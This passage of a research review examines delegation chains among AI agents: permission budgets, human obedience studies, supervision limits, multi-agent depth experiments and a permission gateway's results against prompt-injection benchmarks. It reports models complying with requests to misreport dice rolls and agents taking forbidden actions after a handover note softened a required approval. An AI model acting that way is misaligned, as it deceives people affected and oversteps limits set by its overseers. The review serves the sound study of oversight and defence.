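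| 6 | 0.12 | None |

With these scores, the harm ceiling limits depth by itself, because an agent six handovers down can't even change a calendar entry. It suits a chain whose most serious actions happen near the top. In the shop's chain, the most serious action happens at the bottom, where the last agent spends the money. If a refund scored 0.5, the refund agent could make the payment itself, but the payment agent, three handovers down, could not. The owner would have to change the default or shorten the chain.

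### Why reachable harm cannot grow along the chain

Muruaga's main theorem is that no agent can reach a resource that the agent delegating to it could not reach. The proof compares a delegator (the parent) with its delegate (the child).

1. The child's resources are the overlap between the parent's resources and those of the child's role, so they include nothing that the parent lacked.
2. The child's harm ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and its record of spending is no lower. The child therefore has no more of the budget left than the parent has.
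3. Any resource that fits within the child's remaining budget also fits within the parent's, which is at least as large.

The parent could therefore reach everything the child can reach. The same argument applies to the child's own delegate, and so on down the chain.

The second step depends on the child inheriting the parent's spending. Suppose the parent has a ceiling of 10 and has spent 6, which leaves 4. A child with a ceiling of 8 and no recorded spending would have 8 left, twice as much as its parent. Under Muruaga's rule, the child starts with 6 already spent and has only 2 left.

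Even after delegation, a child must not be able to reach more than its parent. If both have 10 units left and the parent then spends 9, the child will have 9 more units than the parent unless the gateway also updates the child's record. The theorem would therefore not hold for an implementation that copied the parent's spending only once, at the moment of delegation.

The proof does not use the depth ceiling. As Muruaga acknowledges, it also allows every agent to receive the same scope and budget as the one before, so the last agent in a chain of fifty could be as powerful as the first. The theorem prevents authority from growing along the chain, but the designer still has to decide whether it should shrink.

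### Three sub-agents and one budget

Muruaga defines a chain as a single line of delegates, each of which receives its authority from the one before. An orchestrator with three sub-agents starts three chains. Suppose it has 10 units of its harm budget left and lets each sub-agent use up to 10. No sub-agent has more than the orchestrator had, so the theorem holds for each chain, but together the sub-agents could use 30 units.

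| Arrangement | Most the three can spend | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each inherits the remaining 10 | 30 | The total exceeds what the orchestrator had |
| The orchestrator divides the 10 in advance | 10 | One sub-agent may run out while another has units to spare |
| All three draw on one shared ledger | 10 | No sub-agent can spend when the ledger is unavailable |

The model's gateway records spending before each action, and an engineer could close the gap by having it keep one total for the whole session. But the theorem doesn't require a shared total, so proving that a system satisfies the theorem wouldn't show that it keeps one.

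Without a shared ledger, the excess multiplies with depth. If each of the three sub-agents delegated to three more and passed on the same allowance, the nine at the bottom could spend 90 units. A shared ledger would keep the limit at 10, no matter how many levels or agents there are. A depth limit is therefore most useful for capping total harm when there is no shared ledger, and even then it needs a limit on how many sub-agents each agent can delegate to.

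Suppose two sub-agents share permission to buy a single item. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* proposes that a sub-agent check the ledger and reserve the purchase in one indivisible step before ordering, so that the two can't both reserve it. If an order times out, the reservation has to stay in place until someone learns whether the order went through.

Ordinary payment systems prevent duplicate payments by giving a repeated request the same reference number. An AI agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan, such as splitting the order or trying another shop, so the new request looks unrelated to the old one. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the two main unsolved problems in the field are limiting the combined effects of actions and enforcing permissions at the moment an agent acts.

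A bank could keep the ledger for the shop's refunds because it processes every payment. If the sub-agents can also buy advertising, rent computers and order stock from different companies, none of those companies sees the total. The owner would need to route all these purchases through her own gateway.

### Depth limits beside scope limits

*Overlaying Governance* makes a maximum depth optional and relies instead on narrowing scope and treating a delegation as a kind of contract. The system checks the contract's conditions, such as expiry after ten seconds or use only on secure hardware, each time an agent acts. Muruaga includes a depth limit but proves the main result without it. Both papers are consistent with SPKI's decision in 1999 that the number of handovers was a poor measure of how far a permission had spread.

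That agreement is weaker support than it may seem. The current approach to limiting agents comes from a few early sources, which mostly deal with stopping agents from exceeding their permissions. A model built for that purpose would give little importance to the length of a chain, even if long chains were dangerous for another reason, such as instructions changing as they are passed along.

A depth limit is practical because it requires almost no judgement. A gateway can count handovers without understanding the task. A scope limit works only after somebody has listed resources, classified data and assigned harm scores, and any of those choices may be wrong. An owner who is unsure of her scope rules can add a low depth limit as a simple second barrier, provided the agents can't get round it by passing requests to agents that already exist.

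### Permitted actions that are still wrong

Muruaga states that the model doesn't establish whether a permitted action is the right one, and that it leaves the details of most individual actions, such as the recipient and the amount, to other safeguards. If paying a customer and paying a thief both count as "a payment from the shop's account", the gateway will allow either. In Muruaga's tests, many harmful single actions within an agent's scope succeeded.

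Two of the model's checks reduce the problem. The person who starts the session can declare its purpose in advance, and the gateway can refuse kinds of action the purpose doesn't call for. The gateway also requires a single-use approval for actions with a high enough impact score. Each approval is tied to the exact details of the action, so an agent can't obtain consent for £40 and use it for £400. A mistaken £40 refund would still pass both checks if the owner had asked for refunds and didn't notice the mistake when she approved it.

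A permission can also lose its restrictions between the person who grants it and the service that checks it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but issues a credential that authorizes only "may send mail". The mail service accepts the credential and would deliver any document to anyone. A proof about the credential would be sound but would concern a permission the user never gave.

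The permissions an agent needs also depend on which plan it chooses. The same review compares two ways of preparing a report, one that processes approved records on the user's own system and another that collects more data and sends it to an outside company for analysis. The second plan may need every permission it requests. A system that limits permissions to what the plan needs would then approve them all, even though the user could have had an equally good report without sending the data anywhere.

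## Experiments on people who relay orders or supervise machines

A permission system's rules can allow harmful actions, so a designer may want a person in the chain who can object. How readily that person objects seems to depend on their role in the chain. Psychologists have studied people who give harmful orders, pass them on or carry them out, and have tested how often people get machines to cheat for them. Engineers have estimated how many automated vehicles one person can supervise.

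### Passing on an order to give shocks

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a "learner" an electric shock for each mistake in a memory test, raising the voltage every time. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one standard version, 65% of the 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) reports that Yale psychiatrists had predicted about one person in a thousand would do so.

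In a 1974 Australian version of Milgram's obedience experiment, Kilham and Mann split the volunteer's job in two. A "transmitter" passed on the order to give a shock, and an "executant" gave it. The executants believed the transmitter was another volunteer, but he or she worked for the experimenters. Ten of the 25 male executants and four of the 25 female executants obeyed to the end, or 28% overall. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, cite the experiment as evidence that intermediaries obey more than the people who carry out the order. Blass's review gives a rate only for the executants, so it does not show how large the difference was.

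The executants' rate is the lowest that Blass found for a standard version of the experiment, possibly because their orders came from an apparent equal. When Blass showed students a film of an obedient volunteer, the students ranked the experimenter's expertise and his right to give orders as the most likely reasons for the obedience, and a fellow volunteer has neither. If that explains the low rate, adding a link made the person in the middle more obedient and the person at the end less so. But rates in similar experiments ranged from 28% to 91%, so some other difference between laboratories could explain it too. With only 50 executants, the true rate could also be anywhere from about 16% to 42% (95% confidence interval).

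People who give the orders may be no more restrained. In an unpublished 1982 experiment by Shelton, 24 volunteers played the experimenter and directed a "teacher" who gave the shocks. They knew the learner was acting, but didn't know the teacher was too. The teacher became angry, complained of stomach pains and begged to stop, but 22 of the 24 kept ordering higher shocks up to the maximum. The volunteers had just read a detailed account of Milgram's work, which suggests that warning supervisors about blind obedience would not do much by itself. The experiment had no comparison group of people giving shocks themselves, so it doesn't show that giving orders makes people harsher.

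Psychologists still disagree about why Milgram's volunteers kept giving shocks. Milgram thought they felt responsible to the experimenter but not for what he told them to do. Mixon, a critic, thought they trusted the experimenter's assurance that the shocks were painful but not dangerous. The remedy depends on the explanation, because people who feel no responsibility need a real decision to make, while too much trust has to be corrected with evidence about what will happen.

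Contact with the victim may also matter. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) used a shorter series of ten switches ending at 150 volts. In the usual role, where the volunteer only tests the learner, 36 of 40 people pressed all ten. Grzyb and Dolinski expected less obedience from volunteers who had first taught the learner something, and their results partly confirmed this. A person who approves an AI agent's actions usually has no contact with the people they affect.

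### How responsible commanders and intermediaries feel

Later experiments used real, mildly painful shocks and measured how people felt in each role. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim. They measured the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of an action, using people's tendency to judge the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when they feel that they caused the effect. The agents' sense of agency fell when they acted under orders, and the commanders' also fell instead of rising to compensate.

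The 2022 experiments added an intermediary. Commanders chose on each of 60 trials whether to order a shock, and earned five euro cents for each shock. Intermediaries passed on the experimenter's orders, half of which were to give a shock. Another person then pressed the button, except in some of the commanders' trials, where a simple robot pressed it. Afterwards, participants rated how responsible they felt for the outcome.

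| Role | Responsibility, first experiment | Responsibility, second experiment | Average shocks sent, first and second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander of a person | 81% | 76% | 24.3 and 22.5 |
| Commander of a robot | 82% | 86% | 24.1 and 22.6 |
| Intermediary | 56% | 56% | 24.6 and 27.5 |

The responsibility gap is large and appeared in both experiments, which had 40 and 48 participants. But intermediaries had less say, so their lower rating of 56% may be a fair estimate of their share of responsibility rather than an excuse.

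The shock counts don't show that relaying orders makes people crueller. Intermediaries sent more shocks than commanders in the second experiment, but the experimenter had ordered 30. If she had ordered ten, an obedient intermediary would have sent ten, fewer than the average commander chose.

The time-perception measure showed no difference between commanders and intermediaries. It covered only 28 of the 48 participants, because some could not judge the intervals and others had sent too few or too many shocks to analyse. Since participants never pressed the shock button themselves, the sense of agency could have been equally high in both roles or equally low, as Caspar and colleagues acknowledge. They used brain scans from an earlier study to compare these participants with people who gave the shocks directly. Some regions associated with empathy and social perception were more active in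 people who both chose the shock and delivered it. The two studies used different volunteers, however, and the 2022 scans, with 23 usable participants, could reliably detect only large differences between roles.

Ten intermediaries in each experiment refused to relay at least some orders to give a shock. In the first experiment, intermediaries relayed 82% of these orders on average. If three such people formed a chain and each decided independently, about 55% of the orders would reach the end. Real people might not decide independently, since the third could be reassured that two others had already agreed. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because their longest chain had two handovers, from the experimenter to the participant and from the participant to whoever pressed the button.

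Participants who felt more responsible as commanders ordered fewer shocks. Feeling responsible may have restrained them, but they rated their responsibility afterwards, and people who had ordered fewer shocks may have been more willing to accept it. A designer who wants a person to act as a check should still prefer to give them a decision to make, because someone who only forwards instructions has an obvious reason to think the decision is somebody else's.

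People who give orders to a machine instead of a person might even feel more responsible. In the second experiment, those who commanded a robot did, and their brains also responded more strongly to the victim's pain. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people can't shift blame onto a machine with no intentions of its own. But the first experiment found no clear difference in responsibility, and the robot could only press the button it was told to press. An AI agent that chooses its own method and explains its choice would be much easier to blame.

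### Asking a machine to cheat

People can also cheat through an AI agent without saying anything incriminating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with dice in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent per point reported, so reporting all sixes paid 60 cents. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups had a machine report for them, each instructing it in a different way.

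| How the participant gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| No machine: the participant reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules: what to report for each number rolled | About 75% |
| Examples: a choice of honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest training data | About 50% |
| A goal: a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

This first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to use the machine. About half used it, regardless of how they had to instruct it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first experiment. So the effect wasn't caused by forcing people to delegate.

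Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's reluctance to see themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a preference and can leave the machine to work out how to lie, whereas someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie. The drop from 95% to 75% under explicit rules surprised the researchers. Some people seem to find it easier to spell out a lie for a machine than to tell it themselves.

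The dial might exaggerate the effect, because a participant could have read "maximize profit" as a legitimate aim. Rewording the labels to describe how far the machine should prioritise profit made little difference, but the new labels still don't mention lying, so some participants may not have seen the setting as a request to cheat. The main results also held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

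The result was milder when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they usually do with today's AI agents. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent human raters put the share at 40%, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Some writers may have hinted at dishonesty without admitting it, or the raters may have read too much into innocent wording. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

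When the writer asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, although they earned more by complying. The difference remained when machines received the instructions meant for people and people received those meant for machines.

Warnings reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not end it. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity, and it worked best at the end of the user's message. But somebody would have to write such a ban for every task, which is the same difficulty as listing every forbidden combination of permissions. These models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. However, GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain, so newer models are not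 necessarily easier to restrain.

The experiments tested a single handover, but they raise a problem for longer chains. If the shop owner tells her refund agent to "keep refund costs down", it might instruct the next agent to reject valid claims from customers who are unlikely to complain. That instruction is explicitly dishonest, but she didn't write it and may never see it. The agent could show it to her before passing it on. She would then have to approve an explicit rule, which is closer to the condition in which three-quarters of participants stayed honest. Köbis and colleagues did not test this kind of approval, and people may find it easier to approve a dishonest rule than to write one.

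The results also favour putting a person near the end of the chain, where a dishonest instruction has become a specific act. A human agent who saw the order to reject a valid claim might refuse it. But this evidence comes from a game played for cents, and an employee whose job depended on obeying might behave differently.

### How many machines one person can supervise

A person assigned to catch mistakes also needs time to do it. Suppose each drone needs one minute of an operator's attention and then flies alone for nine. The operator can attend to nine others in that time, so in theory one person can manage ten. But if the operator needs two more minutes each time to notice that a drone needs help and work out what it has been doing, each drone takes three minutes. The operator can then attend to only three others in the nine minutes, so the limit falls to four.

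Mary Cummings, an engineer who studied operators of automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on such estimates. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a simulation of identical, independent drones showed that including waiting times cut predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. A 67% cut would reduce an estimate of ten drones to about three.

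The same work covered a highly automated system in which the operator stepped in only for exceptions, a form of veto control. This should have removed most of the queues, but predicted capacity still fell by 36% because the operator had to work out again what was happening. Counting interventions alone therefore overstated how many more drones a person could manage with more automation.

This research doesn't give a single limit on how many machines one person can supervise. *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a US defence intelligence paper, uses a limit of 16 craft for simple tasks. It takes that figure from work on air traffic control and remotely piloted vehicles because research on spacecraft was lacking, and it warns that the limit depends heavily on task complexity. Designers should not treat 16 as a safe number of AI agents for one person to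 supervise.

Agents are likely to be harder to supervise than identical drones. One agent may be writing a contract while another compares suppliers, so the supervisor has to recall a different task when switching between them. Agents' work can also depend on one another's, so if the agent comparing suppliers picks the wrong one, the contract will be wrong even if the agent writing it made no mistake. Supervisors may not check properly even when they have enough time, since Patriot crews often trusted the computer's classification without questioning it.

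These limits apply to how many requests reach a person, which is only loosely related to how many machines are working. Suppose an orchestrator directs 50 sub-agents, and each raises one question an hour that takes the shop owner two minutes to answer. Answering them all would take her 100 minutes every hour. If she also needed four minutes per question to work out what the agent had been doing, ten questions would fill the hour. The orchestrator could answer the other 40 itself, and she could add another hundred sub-agents without extra work as long as it still sent her only ten questions an hour. She would keep the formal right to overrule every agent, but the orchestrator would determine which decisions reached her.

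## Experiments on AI agents that delegate to other agents

Researchers can run the same chain of AI agents hundreds of times and change one part of it, which an army can't do with a missile battery. The results are still hard to interpret, because adding a level to the chain usually changes several things at once: how much of the instruction is lost in handovers, how many errors the agents add or correct, and how much time and money the task takes.

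### A single agent against a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs several sub-agents and checks their work. Agents in a decentralised team debate with one another, and a hybrid team does both. In an independent team, the agents work separately and their answers are never compared. The experiment covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

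The table gives average success rates for the single agent and for the centralised team, which is the closest to a delegation chain.

| Task | Single agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% |
| Working from a command line | 34% | 28% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | 28% |

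The financial work was natural to divide, since one agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's filings. The crafting game was not, because a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the item in three steps. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and their discussion used up the budget. Across all tasks and kinds of team, results fell by an average of 0.3%, but individual changes ranged from an 81% gain to a 70% loss.

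A centralised team has a depth of two, because the person instructs the orchestrator and the orchestrator instructs the sub-agents. Replacing a single agent with such a team adds a handover, but it also adds agents and leaves each with less computation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth. It also doesn't test a third handover. Kim and colleagues separately varied the number of agents, up to nine, which tests the size of a team rather than the length of a chain. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents debated.

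### Adding one level at a time

A *recursive language model* can call another model, or a copy of itself, to work on part of a problem. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a version in which the model writes short programs that search a long document, cut it into pieces and send the pieces to other models, instead of reading the document directly. Those models may be allowed to do the same.

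Zhang and colleagues tested four limits on this process, numbered 0 to 3. They ran the tests on GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls below it, and on Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba. The table shows scores out of 100. It adds one to each limit so that the person's instruction to the first model counts as a handover.

| Model and task | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
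| GPT-5, questions about software | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, research in 1,000 documents | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, classifying and counting entries | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, comparing pairs of entries | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about software | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, research in 1,000 documents | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
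| Qwen3-Coder, classifying and counting entries | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, comparing pairs of entries | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Extra depth mostly helped GPT-5, especially when it had to compare every pair of entries in a list. Qwen3-Coder got steadily worse at questions about software with extra depth, but much better at research. So the best depth limit depended on both the model and the task.

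This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of depth, but it has limitations. At depth 2, the models below the first could only answer questions, whereas from depth 3 some of them could also write and run programs. The comparison between depths 3 and 4 is cleaner, and five of the eight scores rose, two fell and one stayed the same. Each depth is also a maximum, so a model allowed four handovers may have used fewer. The experimenters did not hold total computation constant. The pair-comparison task had only 20 questions, so even GPT-5's large gain is uncertain.

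Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran a replication with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 at depths of two and three, and the results were less favourable. The third handover never improved scores. On classifying and counting, it lowered DeepSeek's score from 42.1 to 33.7 and Kimi's from 60.0 to 55.0. On the easier task of finding a phrase in a long text, DeepSeek's score fell from 85% to 70% and Kimi's stayed at 90%.

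Wang ran each condition once, with 20 questions, so DeepSeek's fall from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions, which could easily be chance. The evidence is better that the method was a mistake for this job, because both models found every phrase when they simply read the text. In one failure at depth three, DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" in a document but answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it must have learned in training.

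The replication's scores also overstate one benefit of delegation. DeepSeek's score for classifying and counting rose from 0 without recursion to 42.1 at depth two. But Wang found that the model had often found the right answer without recursion and lost marks because it wrote a long explanation instead of using the required format.

### Agents trained to choose when to delegate

The models in those experiments had no special training in delegation. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained agents to decide when to start copies of themselves and what to ask them to do. Each agent earned a reward for completing its own task. In some experiments it also earned a bonus based on the proportion of its sub-agents that succeeded, so it couldn't increase the bonus just by starting more of them.

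One test used a crafting game in which making an item may require making other items first. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on recipes with four to six layers of ingredients, then tested it on recipes with up to nine. They allowed up to six levels of recursion in training and twelve in testing. The trained agents solved much harder tasks than those they had practised on, delegating up to ten levels deep. In one version, a single agent had enough working memory for the entire task, so the comparison didn't depend on limiting its memory.

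These results show that a long chain can work, at least under good conditions. The game divides into smaller jobs of the same kind, and a program can check whether each one succeeded. Neither is true of an instruction to "sort out the supplier problem". The trained system also differed from a single agent in depth, number of agents and total computation, so the experiment doesn't show that depth alone caused the gain.

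Training can also improve how agents judge delegated work. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes down its criteria for success before a sub-agent starts, so it can't adjust them to suit the result. On two text-game benchmarks, its average scores were 5.4 and 13.1 points higher than those of other recursive agents. The criteria helped little until the researchers trained the model to write them, using an outside judge or program to determine which attempts had succeeded. Lyu and colleagues note that most earlier training stopped at one level of sub-agents, often without updating the sub-agents themselves. According to *SearchSwarm* (2026), Kimi's developers trained only the main agent in their Agent Swarm system.

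*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion with any constant number of levels can solve no more kinds of problem than a single model that manages its own notes well. Recursion gains extra power only if its depth can grow with the problem, which suggests that a fixed limit on the depth of delegation gives up that power. However, the proof concerns what a system could compute in principle and does not account for the mistakes that real agents make.

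### What an instruction loses in a handover

An orchestrator may have important information and fail to pass it on. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured how often this happened when AI agents built other AI agents. An orchestrator gathered a client's requirements and gave the programming to a sub-agent that received only what the orchestrator wrote. In 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%, the orchestrator had a necessary detail but left it out of every message. The true rate is probably higher, because this count excludes details that arrived after the sub-agent had written the code. On tasks involving compliance reviews, builds with this fault scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others.

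Complicated jobs may explain some of that gap, since they both lose more details and score worse. Still, the orchestrator already had instructions to "include relevant context", so such general advice was not enough.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in web search. Delegating searches to another agent brought no consistent gain in accuracy. On questions about events after the orchestrator's training, delegation could make the answers much worse, while the same model did much better when it used the search tool itself. The orchestrator sometimes distorted the question when passing it on. This is a particular danger with recent events, because an orchestrator that knows nothing about them is poorly placed to phrase the question.

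Despite these losses, handing work to a new agent can reduce mistakes, because a model tends to make more of them as material accumulates in its working memory, and a new agent starts with very little. Anchan and Sen (2026) model this trade-off in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. Suppose an agent reconciles a shop's ledger, one transaction at a time. Its chance of a mistake is about 1% on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the hundredth. Alternatively, a new agent takes over every five transactions, using the original task and a summary from the previous agent. Each handover has a 2% chance of causing a failure. Multiplying the chances of success for every transaction and handover gives the following results.

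| Transactions | Handovers between agents | One agent gets everything right | The series of agents gets everything right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 3 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 19 | Less than 0.01% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen chose these error rates as an illustration. They then measured one model's real error rates on a similar task, and predicted that a series of agents would do better than a single agent after about ten transactions. The series did do better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but these were the only lengths they tested, so the threshold of about ten remains a prediction.

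Each new agent in this model can still read the original task. If it received only its predecessor's version, a mistake in one summary could change the instructions for every later agent. The result therefore supports handing over long jobs more than it supports relaying instructions from agent to agent. It also explains part of a wider disagreement. Anchan and Sen describe a proof that a single agent does at least as well as a team with the same total computation, because a summary can't contain more information than its source. The proof assumes that the single agent uses a long record perfectly, but real models don't.

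### Requirements that turn into advice

A handover can mention a restriction but make it sound optional. Suppose the shop owner's rule is that nobody may issue a refund until the kettle has come back. If one agent tells the next that "the kettle hasn't arrived yet, but this is a formality", the next agent learns that the kettle is still out but not that the refund must wait until it comes back.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,296 trials of delegation between agents, using invented office tasks. In every trial, a reviewing agent correctly identified a reason the work had to stop, such as a missing security approval. An acting agent that could not see the full policy then received a handover note. When the note stated the restriction unchanged, the acting agent never broke it. When the note left the approval for somebody later in the chain to settle,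 the restriction lost its binding force in 77% of cases and the agent took a forbidden action in 61%. After a series of summaries, the restriction lost its binding force in 97% of cases, but the agent took a forbidden action in only 32%.

The 97% cannot be attributed to depth, because the procedures with more handovers also changed the wording and format of the notes, and one model simulated the whole series of handovers in a single response. A lightly summarised note produced no forbidden actions, so the note's content probably mattered at least as much as the number of agents that had handled it.

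The same experiment tested whether an acting agent would question a doubtful instruction. Agents given the damaged notes and only their standard instructions took the forbidden action 85% of the time. Telling them to check for visible authorisation cut this to 1.6%, and a strict version of that instruction, or a simulated lookup of the permission, cut it to zero. So the agents were able to check but mostly didn't unless told to. Their standard instructions were to treat the note as authoritative and its caveats as no reason to stop, which must account for some of the 85%. The trials concerned missing approvals, so they don't show how agents respond to a delegator that is deliberately trying to misuse them.

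Repairing the note worked as well as telling the agent to check. Restoring the full restriction reduced forbidden actions from 85% to zero. In a separate comparison, an explicit label that the work must stop was enough by itself, but naming the missing approval without the label left forbidden actions at 73%. Repairing the note also helps the next agent, which inherits it. If an agent spots the problem but passes on the damaged note, its successor has to spot it again.

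### Errors that spread and errors that agents correct

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures created, based on records of what the agents did. The increase in failed tasks was much smaller, at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the estimate of extra work did not reliably predict success by itself.

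An orchestrator did help with one kind of error, in which agents failed to use a fact they had already established. This happened in about 16% to 25% of cases with single agents and 24% with independent teams, but only 8% with centralised teams, apparently because the orchestrator compared the sub-agents' work before combining it. Hybrid teams, which had an orchestrator and also discussion among the agents as a further check, had more misunderstandings between agents than centralised teams did (12% of cases compared with 2%).

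Deeper delegation can lead to more mistakes when every level has to perform the same difficult operation. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's decline to errors in the programs it wrote. At greater depths, more models in the chain had to write programs, so there were more places for errors to occur. GPT-5 made fewer such errors and could benefit from dividing the work.

Williamson's formula, in which each handover preserves a fixed fraction of the principal's intentions, predicts a steady decline with depth. The scores don't follow that pattern, because the formula leaves out the benefit of giving each agent a smaller problem. It may still describe how much of the instructions is preserved at each handover. A deeper chain could answer more questions correctly while losing more of the owner's restrictions, but none of these experiments measured both in the same chain.

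### Time and money

Delegation nearly always increased communication. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a single agent took about 7 turns to finish, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. When the total budget is fixed, more turns leave less computation for each turn, and they estimate that agents in teams of more than three or four have too little.

Deeper delegation can increase delay much more than expense. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a phrase by reading the text itself, 89 seconds at depth two and 345 seconds at depth three, even though it processed less text at depth three than at depth two. Wang attributes the delay partly to agents that kept launching new calls to verify answers they already had. An owner with a veto might be able to use those minutes, but only if the agents hadn't already acted.

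Cost didn't always rise with depth. On the task of comparing pairs, GPT-5 averaged 69 cents a question without calling other models, 33 cents at depths two and three, and 39 cents at depth four. Qwen3-Coder's cost for a question about software rose from 18 cents to 92 cents to $1.88, then fell to $1.65 at depth four, while its score kept dropping. Delegation can also save time if sub-agents work in parallel. Gandhi and colleagues report that their trained agents finished suitable tasks up to 2.5 times as fast as a single agent.

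### Tests of the Agentic Principal Chain

Besides Muruaga's proof that no agent can reach a resource its delegator could not, *Bounded Agents* reports 3,154 test instances of the Agentic Principal Chain's gateway. Only 99 of these concern delegation chains, with depths from two to eight. The gateway handled all 99 correctly, allowing 23 requests and refusing 76.

*Bounded Agents* usefully checks that the program follows its own rules. But it tests the permission code with prepared requests, so it can't show whether a language model eight handovers down the chain would still understand the task. It also doesn't give separate results for each depth of delegation.

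Most of the other instances test whether the gateway stops harmful actions by an agent that an attacker has already misled. For the AgentDojo tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly into the agent's work, so the result did not depend on whether the model would resist. The other two benchmarks assumed that the agent would attempt the harmful action.

| Benchmark and type of harm | Attacks that succeed without the gateway | With the gateway |
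|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruption | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gateway did best against harms that need a forbidden combination of actions, and worst where one permitted action was harmful by itself. The zero success rates for attacks also depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, successful data theft rose from zero to 39.9%. An attack split across two sessions also got through.

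The gateway also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed. Muruaga measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairings of a legitimate task with an attack. Without the gateway, the agent completed about 84% of the legitimate tasks. The rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved actions that needed consent, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused all such actions. On banking tasks, it fell by 10.0 points with approval and 18.8 points when the gateway refused. On travel tasks, there was no measurable drop with approval.

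The smaller loss assumes that someone is always available to give approval. While a shop owner slept, the loss would be closer to the larger one. The tests also used a single agent with its tools, so they don't show whether the loss would grow along a chain as each handover narrowed the permissions further.

### Thresholds and newer models

Anchan and Sen's crossing point of ten refers to steps in a task, and Kim and colleagues' estimate of three or four refers to agents sharing a budget. None of the measured thresholds is a maximum number of handovers. Direct comparisons of depth gave conflicting results. A third handover never helped in the replication with DeepSeek and Kimi, a fourth sometimes helped GPT-5, and trained agents used about ten levels in a game that suited them. A limit of two or three might be sensible for a particular product, but these experiments don't establish it as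 a general rule.

Newer models may change the results in either direction. Kim and colleagues found that teams bring diminishing returns once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks, and this finding held up best in their statistical checks. As models improve, single agents will pass that level on more of today's tasks, and the case for a team will weaken. But people will also give better models longer and harder jobs, where dividing the work may help again. Anthropic withdrew one of the nine models during the study, so the researchers ran the last two sets of tasks without it.

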